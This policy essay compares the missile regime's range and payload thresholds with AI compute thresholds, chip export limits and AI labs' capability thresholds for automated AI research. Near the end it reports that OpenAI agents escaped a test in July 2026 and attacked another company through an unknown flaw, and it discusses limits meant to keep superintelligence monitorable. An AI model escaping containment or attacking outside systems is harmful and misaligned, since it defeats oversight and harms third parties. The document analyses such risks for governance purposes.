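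But South Africa had announced that it would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, before the sanctions. It was giving up the bombs that the missile might have carried, and its white minority government was negotiating its own replacement, so the missile had probably lost its main military purpose. The pressure over missiles mattered more for what happened next, because South Africa could have kept the plants even after losing interest in the missile. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (1993) argued that the launcher would have given South Africa an intercontinental missile that a future government could sell. That was speculation, but keeping the plants would have made such a sale possible.

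### Eastern Europe's old Soviet missiles

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia destroyed their Category I missiles in the 1990s and early 2000s, when they hoped to join NATO and the European Union. They had inherited the missiles from the Warsaw Pact, the defunct Soviet-led alliance, and Sidhu notes that many were old. These governments therefore gave up little of value to please countries whose help they badly wanted. Slovakia still has not been admitted to the regime, which suggests that other rewards mattered more than membership.

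Even so, the threshold had more effect here than in Argentina or South Africa. The United States wanted new members to give up their offensive Category I missiles, and a defence ministry could identify these from its inventory. Nobody had to prove that Hungary meant to use a Scud for a nuclear attack. The rule's effect still depended on how much the applicant wanted to join and how much the members wanted to admit it, as Ukraine's admission with its Scuds showed.

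### The countries that went ahead

India and Israel had started their rocket programmes long before 1987 and had already benefited from Western technology. The embargo still made India's work harder. The United States persuaded France not to sell India rocket engine technology, and in 1993 persuaded Russia to sell only finished engines for India's space launcher, not the means to produce them. According to later reports, India received 60 to 80 per cent of what Russia had originally agreed to transfer. Bowen thought in 1997 that India's missiles would have been much further along without the embargo. India could nevertheless send a nuclear warhead across Asia by the time it joined the regime.

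North Korea had little trade with the West to lose, and missile sales were one of its main sources of foreign currency. It sold Scuds to Iran and Syria, and Nodongs, which fly about 1,000 km, to Iran and Pakistan. In the 1990s Karp argued that the regime had kept North Korea, Iran and Iraq behind a "Scud barrier", limited to technology derived from that missile and an old Soviet air-defence missile. North Korea later got past it. In 2010 it displayed the Musudan, apparently based on a missile from Soviet submarines, and in 2017 it tested missiles that could reach the United States.

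Some of the help came from inside the regime. In 1997 it emerged that components, plans and production technology for a 2,000 km missile had gone from Russia to Iran, though Russia denied involvement. Karp called Russia's compliance "dubious or its law enforcement comical". China, which had promised to follow the guidelines, also failed to stop its firms from helping. American officials alleged in diplomatic cables that Chinese-made steering vanes for rockets were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010.

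The regime therefore did best with countries that relied on imports and wanted something from the West. Karp rejects the view that it succeeded only where it was easy, and says that every success took a concerted effort. The Condor's missing parts seem to confirm this, but the effort does not show that a programme would have survived without it.

### What the statistical studies compare

Comparing many countries at once is a better way to separate the regime's effect from everything else. In *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime*, Knox (2017) compiled a dataset of all the ballistic missiles that nations held in May 2017 and traced how they had spread over time, globally and by region. Knox concludes that the regime slowed the spread and kept new missile powers to fairly basic missiles. Knox also criticises the regime for leaving out the Middle East, and some of its members for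 subverting it.

Knox wrote this working paper in an undergraduate research programme at the University of Pennsylvania. Its main comparison is between periods, which cannot separate the effect of the regime from that of the end of the Cold War. The spread might also have slowed because the keenest buyers already had missiles. A list of what countries held in 2017 leaves out any missiles they had already scrapped. A history based on that list will undercount the earlier spread, and so understate any slowdown, unless it adds those missiles back.

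A peer-reviewed study with a stronger design, *Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley 2008), followed 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 to estimate what made a country more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. The probability rose with the number of bordering states that had them. Norms arising from the regime lowered the probability, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbours' missiles. This matches the individual cases quite well, since Pakistan had a missile-armed neighbour and South Africa did not.

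Barkley could compare countries with different neighbours in the same year, so the finding about neighbours is fairly secure. The finding about the regime is weaker because the regime existed for only the last third of the period studied, mostly after the Cold War.

*Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) presents data on every land-attack cruise missile that national militaries deployed between 1991 and 2015. It first models which countries acquired such missiles, and then how sophisticated their arsenals were. Among countries that had the missiles, members of the regime had more sophisticated arsenals. The regime restricts exports but leaves members free to arm themselves, so this finding does not mean that it failed. Members may supply each other while outsiders have less access, or countries with advanced industries may be more likely to join.

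Nobody appears to have published a statistical test of the range and payload thresholds themselves. Such a test would have to compare the spread of missiles just above the thresholds with the spread of missiles just below them.

### Did refusals create rival suppliers?

Some critics think that the controls did worse than fail. CSIS calls them "largely self-defeating" and names Turkey, South Korea, Israel and China as countries whose missile or drone industries gained from American refusals. The argument needs four premises:

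1. The United States refused to sell a country missiles or drones because of the MTCR.
2. That country then bought something comparable elsewhere, or built it.
3. The rival seller or the new industry would have been much weaker without such refusals.
4. Rival sellers impose fewer conditions on their customers than the United States would have.

If all four are true, refusing a sale may leave more weapons in the world, under looser control, than approving it.

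Turkey is a weaker example than it looks. CSIS blames the MTCR for the fact that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones in February 2022 rather than American ones. But the Bayraktar TB2 is too small for Category I, so the strong presumption of denial would not have stopped the United States from selling a similar drone. Turkey may well have developed its industry because it could not get larger American drones, but this supports the argument only if the reason was the MTCR and not, for example, opposition in Congress. Turkey is also an MTCR partner, so it has promised to apply the same rules to its own exports.

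South Korea's missile programme was older than the regime, and the threat from North Korea gave it a reason to continue. The controls may have changed which kinds of missile the country built. According to Arms Control Today, both South Korea and Taiwan gave up ballistic missile programmes and then developed potent cruise missiles. That supports the second premise, but South Korea has belonged to the regime since 2001, so it is not really a supplier outside the rules.

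Israel's history partly contradicts the argument. After the 1973 war, the United States supplied Israel with Lance missiles. In 1978 Taiwan tested the Ching Feng, which was allegedly based on Lance technology and on designs Israel provided. CSIS itself calls this an early sign that missiles given to allies could be hard to contain. If the allegation is true, the sale helped create a new missile producer. Knox likewise finds that missile transfers can speed up a buyer's own development, so selling is not a reliable way to prevent rivals either.

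China is the critics' best example, but only for drones. After the United States refused to sell them drones, Saudi Arabia and the UAE bought Chinese ones, which CSIS says come without the restrictions that the United States attaches. The MTCR was probably not the only obstacle to an American sale, however. The regime's refusals cannot have created China's ballistic missile industry. By March 1988, when the regime was less than a year old, China had already sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km, and it had developed the M-9 and M-11 for export during the 1980s.

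Sidhu makes a similar claim about India, whose government justified making its own components partly as protection against "various embargoes/denial regimes". This justification is good evidence that the embargo helped India's missile builders win support at home. Sidhu also describes a series of missile tests by Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea after 1987 as partly a response to the regime. The tests are poor evidence of this, because a missile that flew in 1987 or 1988 must have been in development for years.

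North Korea and Iran best fit the pattern for ballistic missiles. Maitre and Héau argue that tighter controls pushed some states towards making their own missiles, and both countries later became suppliers. Maitre and Héau see this as a sign that the controls worked, and also as the reason the controls are now basically irrelevant to those countries. But nobody suggests that the partners should have sold North Korea missiles to discourage it from building them. Refusing to sell to these countries did some harm, but selling more, as the critics recommend, would have been worse.

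### Delay, cost and a shared definition

The regime's defenders reply that it was never supposed to stop every programme. Gormley, a specialist on cruise missiles, reports Speier's view that the regime should slow development and make missiles less reliable, less sophisticated and therefore easier to shoot down. Karp says its greatest value is in reducing tensions where possible and "buying time" elsewhere. Mistry, in *Beyond the MTCR*, is less impressed but does not really disagree, and thinks the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent it from building them in the end.

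According to Bowen, the embargo almost stopped work on Brazil's space launcher, even though Brazil reportedly got some guidance technology on the black market. When Brazil renounced long-range military missiles and joined the regime, it became eligible for help with the launcher.

This defence is hard to test without a forecast, because almost any late missile can be counted as a success. In November 1995, American intelligence estimated that no country besides the declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. The estimate relied partly on the MTCR remaining a "substantial barrier", and a review panel led by a former CIA director, Robert Gates, thought it relied on the regime too much. The forecast held, and North Korea's tests in 2017 came more than six years after the forecast period ended. The regime may have contributed to the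 delay, but so may North Korea's extreme poverty and its famine in the 1990s.

Delaying a missile program achieves little unless circumstances change in the meantime. Argentina's politics changed before its missile was ready, but India and Pakistan were still rivals when their missiles were ready, and by then both had nuclear weapons.

The thresholds also offered a shared definition of an unacceptable missile, the benefit most closely tied to the numbers. CSIS, though critical, accepts that the 500 kg and 300 km threshold became a sort of international norm that even violators vaguely acknowledged. The United Nations Security Council used the regime's Annex to define which missile goods countries could not send to Iran and North Korea. But those embargoes covered nearly everything on the list, in both Category I and Category II, so the Council relied more on the partners' technical work than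 on their threshold.

The threshold itself seems to have mattered most for missiles close to it. Eastern European governments used it to decide which missiles to scrap, South Korea and the United States settled on it in 2001, and exporters kept ranges to 280 or 290 km to stay under it. A threshold of 200 or 400 km would probably have changed some of those outcomes, but it would have made no difference to the Condor II, South Africa's 1,500 km rocket or the missiles that North Korea can now fire at the United States.

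## Compute thresholds for AI

Several governments now sort AI models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, much as the missile regime sorts missiles by range and payload. Extra legal duties apply once training compute passes a threshold. Like range and payload, training compute is a proxy for danger, because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable, including at dangerous tasks.

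Compute thresholds are usually set in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication on numbers with decimals. The European Union uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California uses 10²⁶, ten times as much.

### How to count the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer trains it by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and then adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

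training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that Meta gives the same figure.

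The rule needs care with newer designs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above it. The smaller figure is correct because the legal thresholds are based on the operations used in training, and the computer performs none for the parameters a token doesn't use.

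A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip at the time, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A company that rents out computers could make this estimate without seeing the model.

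Heim and Koessler list this among several advantages of compute thresholds. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so they know how much compute they will use before they start, while a limit based on test results can only apply once a model exists. Training compute costs almost nothing to calculate. A developer who uses less of it with the same methods usually gets a weaker model. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, think lawmakers chose compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous models easy to identify in advance, though imperfectly.

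### The thresholds in law

These are the main thresholds and their status in December 2026:

| Law | Threshold | Status | What it triggers | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce |
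| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Safety and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from large developers | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State legislature |

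President Biden's order of October 2023 had little time to work. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that had officially reached its general threshold, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold as a proxy for a less precise test of capability. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way, using criteria such as the number of users. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent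 of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and August 2026 as the start of the Commission's full enforcement powers.

California's law requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. New York then rewrote its act to match much of California's. The amended text gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days (New York State Senate, 2026). Both states impose the heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York opened its registration portal in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois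 has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027.

In New York, a new state office will recommend updates to the law every year from 2028, but the office cannot itself change the definition of a frontier model. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without reopening the whole Act, though the EU's member governments and parliament may object. This is still far easier than getting all 35 MTCR members to agree.

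None of these laws lets an official refuse permission to train or release a model because of its training compute. The MTCR, by contrast, applies a strong presumption of denial to exports of missiles above its threshold. In California, training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations mostly leads to paperwork, though large developers are also legally required to follow the safety framework they publish.

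One American rule came close to an MTCR for AI models. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful models if their developers kept the parameters private. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives the rule's threshold as 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Companies had until May 2025 to comply, but that month the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still describes it as unenforced.

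Some researchers want a treaty that bans AI training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include a numerical limit. Two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. The lowest limit is a thousandth of the highest and would have banned the training of every model named so far in this section, including DeepSeek-V3.

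### Two drifts in opposite directions

Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that the compute used in notable training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, training compute grows tenfold in 20 months, so many models soon exceed a threshold set just above the largest one. In July 2024, only one model available in the EU had officially passed 10²⁵ FLOP, though by outside estimates a handful more had. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 165 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10²⁶ FLOP.

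Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. In a 2024 paper cited by Heim and Koessler, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023. At the central rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months.

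OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with less than a sixth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed also halves about every eight months. The EU's fixed threshold therefore covers the older, weaker model but not the newer, better one. Not all of the saving came from better algorithms, since DeepSeek also trained V3 on the output of another of its models.

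The two drifts require opposite adjustments to the threshold. A regulator would have to raise it about fourfold each year to keep roughly the same number of developers above it, but cut it by almost two-thirds each year to keep the same level of capability above it. Leaving it unchanged would achieve neither aim. Starting from 10²⁶, the threshold after three years would be 6.4 × 10²⁷ under the first policy and 4.4 × 10²⁴ under the second, a ratio of about 1,450.

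The AI Act does not settle which aim the Commission should pursue. It directs the Commission to adjust the threshold to reflect "the state of the art", which suggests raising it as the leading models grow. But it also cites algorithmic improvements as a reason for adjustment, and these would normally justify lowering it. The Commission has so far left the threshold at 10²⁵.

Heim and Koessler add that regulators can raise the threshold if they learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or if society gets better at coping with misuse. They also note that cheaper chips bring smaller companies within reach of the threshold without making a given model more dangerous. California and New York partly solve this problem with a revenue test, which keeps the heaviest duties on companies with high revenue however many models pass 10²⁶. The test does not address capable models below the threshold.

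The fourfold rate describes the whole field, and individual companies can differ from it widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5 in 2025. That is three times its estimate for GPT-4, whereas growth at the fourfold rate would have made it nearly 30 times. Epoch also thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, even though GPT-5 performed better. OpenAI had found ways to improve a model other than enlarging the first stage of training.

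### Capability from other sources

A missile's owner can extend its range by reducing its payload, and an AI developer can similarly make up for less training compute in several ways.

The simplest way to get better results from a trained model is to let it work longer on each problem. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt the problem many times and keep the best attempt. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens. This is one 47-millionth of the compute Meta used to train it. A user could run the model a thousand times longer than usual on a hard problem, and the extra compute would still be negligible compared with the compute used in training.

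How much this can achieve is uncertain. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length and try repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in general. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the gains level off, so a model like GPT-4 could probably not make good use of 100,000 times more computing time. But the same paper describes a serious problem for the thresholds. A legal limit that included computing time would depend on how people used the model as well as on the model itself, so a developer would not know at release whether the model was over the limit.

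Reinforcement learning is another substitute. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming, and strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore compute used after the main training run, because it usually added only about 1 per cent and would be inconvenient to track. But in July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run. A regulator who followed the 2024 advice would miss about half of the total for such a model.

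Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on selected examples, takes little compute but can make a model much more capable in one field. New York's law counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A start-up that buys or downloads another company's frontier model and fine-tunes it therefore seems to escape the law's duties, even if the result is more dangerous than the original.

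In distillation, a developer trains a small student model on the output of a large teacher model. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that a student trained with less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could be nearly as capable as a teacher above it. The Commission could still classify the student as risky on other grounds. The act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. The state dropped that clause when it brought its definitions into line with California's.

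The laws count these sources of capability differently:

| Source of capability | EU AI Act | California and New York | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counted | Counted | Not specified |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted, as a way to enhance the model before release | Counted by name | Not specified |
| Distillation | Counts the work of generating the teacher's examples, but does not mention the teacher's own training | Counts the student's training only | Not specified |
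| Computing time at use | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Heim and Koessler and their critics both cite 2023 estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can together be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations could match an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁶. The estimates predate models that reason at length, so the upper end may now be too low.

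### Chips made to fit the limits

The United States also limits exports of the chips used to train AI, and chip manufacturers have designed products to fit the limits as openly as any missile maker has. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both 4,800 in processing performance and 600 gigabytes per second in the rate of data exchange with other chips. Processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

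Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It slowed the connections of its next chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800. Slower connections hinder training when thousands of chips work on one model, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

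The Commerce Department closed this gap a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test, which put the A800 and H800 over the limit on processing performance alone. It also limited performance per square millimetre of chip, to stop companies from combining many small chips. It added a lower tier of controls that, for many chips, began at a processing performance of 2,400.

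Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, so it is poorly suited to training large models. But it reads from its memory about 20 per cent faster than the H100, and memory speed is often what limits a chip when a finished model is producing text. The new limits did not cover memory speed, so they pushed Nvidia towards a chip suited to running models, just as developers were learning to make models more capable by using more computation when running them.

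American policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the Commerce Department's measure. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The MTCR uses the same two standards for its two categories.

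According to the Compute Law Blog, the new rule covers chips with processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so it now measures memory speed. The H200's processing performance is about 15,800, and that of the MI325X, made by Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, is about 20,900. This time the government seems to have fitted the limit to the chips. The text in the Federal Register also limits quantity, which the missile thresholds never did. A company may not send more of a product to China and Macau than half the amount it sells to customers for use in the United States.

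Officials may not apply these conditions strictly. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the export bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The same month, the bureau tightened the rules elsewhere. A Chinese company can rent chips in another country's data centres instead of importing them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule aimed at this practice. It restricts chip sales to overseas data centres that could serve companies from countries under American arms embargoes, and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Under such a rule, the numbers that define a restricted chip matter less than the seller's knowledge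 of who will use it.

Officials in the 1990s had similar trouble with ordinary computers. In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell computers that could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Commercial machines soon reached that speed, and in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as so powerful that the government classed it as a weapon. The government kept raising the general limit for these countries, to 28,000 million operations per second in August 2000, 85,000 million in January 2001 and 190,000 million a year later. Congress's auditors complained in 2002 that officials had not properly analysed how the latest increase would affect national security. By then the limit, which was originally based on a judgement about dangerous uses, mostly followed the speed of computers already on sale.

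### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are connected only through a series of loose relationships. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier. They conclude that compute should only be used to identify models that deserve a closer look. Test results should then determine what precautions a model needs. A crude measure can justify a light duty, such as notifying the government, but not a burdensome one.

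*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail. Sara Hooker then led the research arm of Cohere, which competes with larger AI laboratories partly by building smaller models. Her first complaint, a fair one, is that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The Pentagon's working group based the missile thresholds on a map of Korea and an estimate of a bomb's weight, but no comparable reasoning is public for the AI numbers. Both seem to reflect the compute used to train the largest models in 2023. That is a reasonable starting point for a precautionary threshold, but somebody has to keep revising it.

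Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. She also notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six, Llama-3 8B took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon 180B, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The example still supports Hooker, but much less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

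She is more convincing on loopholes. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, such as DNA. A developer could avoid it by keeping such data just under half of the total. At least one biological model also exceeded the threshold sixfold without looking clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, so the threshold may have caught models that didn't matter.

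Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. The percentile would correct for the first drift, since it always catches the same share of models, but not for the second, because models below the line would keep improving. The threshold would also depend on how many small models people released that year, and a developer planning a training run could not be sure whether it would exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. This has some of the same faults, but a developer could look it up.

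Others have defended fixed thresholds on the grounds that they trigger only light duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts Hooker's criticisms for rules that would stop a company from deploying a model, but not for a duty to register. Registering a harmless model takes a rich company little time, but without registration the government may not know that a dangerous model exists. Until governments have agencies that can test models well, compute and cost may be the only practical measures.

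This answers the complaint that the thresholds catch too much, but they can also miss dangerous models. In 2024 that objection had a good answer too. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear first in models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler similarly doubted that improvements after training would let a model overtake much larger ones. GPT-5 weakens both arguments. If Epoch's estimates are right, it was better than a model trained with more compute, and its 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations put it below the threshold that California and New York later adopted.

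The EU is better prepared for models like GPT-5 than California and New York are. GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as risky. The two states have a threshold of 10²⁶ and no similar power to classify smaller models. A company that released a model like GPT-5 in California today would not have to publish the safety report that the state requires for a frontier model, unless the company's own count, unlike Epoch's, put the model above 10²⁶. OpenAI publishes such reports anyway, and a company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ still has general duties. But the state laws do not cover a company that never trains a model that large.

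Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly accepts compute thresholds, but for a narrower purpose than lawmakers gave them. *Beyond Training* still considers them useful for identifying models at the training stage, but not for governing what happens afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists long reasoning, distillation and fine-tuning as ways around them, and agrees with Hooker that progress in algorithms keeps weakening any fixed number. The case for using thresholds as a first filter still holds, because the largest training runs produce very capable models and asking about them takes little effort. It would be stronger if every law also had a way to cover capable models below the threshold.

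The proposed treaties would rely much more heavily on the same number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and a ban above 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations would use it to decide that. The treaties' supporters can answer that rival governments would need a limit that inspectors could check, and that operations are easier to verify than capabilities. But a fixed limit would still weaken as algorithms improved. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, 27 months after the treaty was signed developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what had taken 10²⁵ at signing, unless the treaty also slowed research into more efficient training.

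## Capability thresholds for AI

A capability threshold applies to an AI model once it can do something specified in advance, such as completing a research project without human help. A compute threshold instead depends on how much computation the developer used to train the model, regardless of what the model can do. A ban on an activity, such as letting AI design its successor, would apply to weak and strong models alike.

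Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold does not loosen as training methods improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year, roughly twice the rate Ho and colleagues had estimated. However, a capability threshold is harder to apply, because nobody can test a model before it exists and the result depends heavily on how the test is done.

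### Thresholds in the laboratories' own policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written thresholds for automated AI research into a published safety policy. They are worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a better AI, which builds the next one faster still, until people can no longer follow or correct the process. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

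| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI fits two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Published risk reports, plus stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, "High" | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Safeguards during development as well |
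| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has sped up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost | The same, with stricter security |

These thresholds are all descriptions of capabilities, not test scores. Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests that should raise an alarm before a model reaches a threshold, but someone still has to judge from the test results and the company's rate of progress whether the model fits the description.

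The descriptions can be ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take its phrase about two years of progress in one to mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. Suppose a research project is half people's work and half waiting for experiments. If the researchers work twice as fast, the project takes three-quarters as long, so progress speeds up by only a third. A model that doubled researchers' productivity could therefore meet the threshold on the second reading but fall well short of it on the first. Anthropic defined the threshold more clearly in the next version, 3.1.

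OpenAI's Critical threshold has a different weakness, which is that the speed-up must last for several months before it counts. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how quickly a new generation might then arrive. If "several" means three, the company could build three more generations before it was sure it had crossed the threshold. The alternative test, a superhuman AI researcher, could apply sooner, but the critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework gives no criterion for it, though AI is already superhuman at some narrow research tasks. OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, but according to the critique, the framework never defines these either.

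A company can also change what it has committed to do when it reaches its own threshold. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic's original September 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise and made some commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Publishing risk reports helps outsiders judge the company but does not stop a training run.

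The clearest dispute so far over whether a model had crossed a threshold concerned hacking, for which OpenAI has separate High and Critical levels. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, using a previously unknown software flaw. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one giving control over a computer's operating system. OpenAI had classed its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High.

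In an announcement about a more advanced model, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability. This standard applies the same threshold more strictly, because the company acts unless it can show that the model falls below it. It also reduces the incentive to test carelessly, since a weak test cannot show that.

### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, is a proposal to other laboratories. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.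 The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not specify where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

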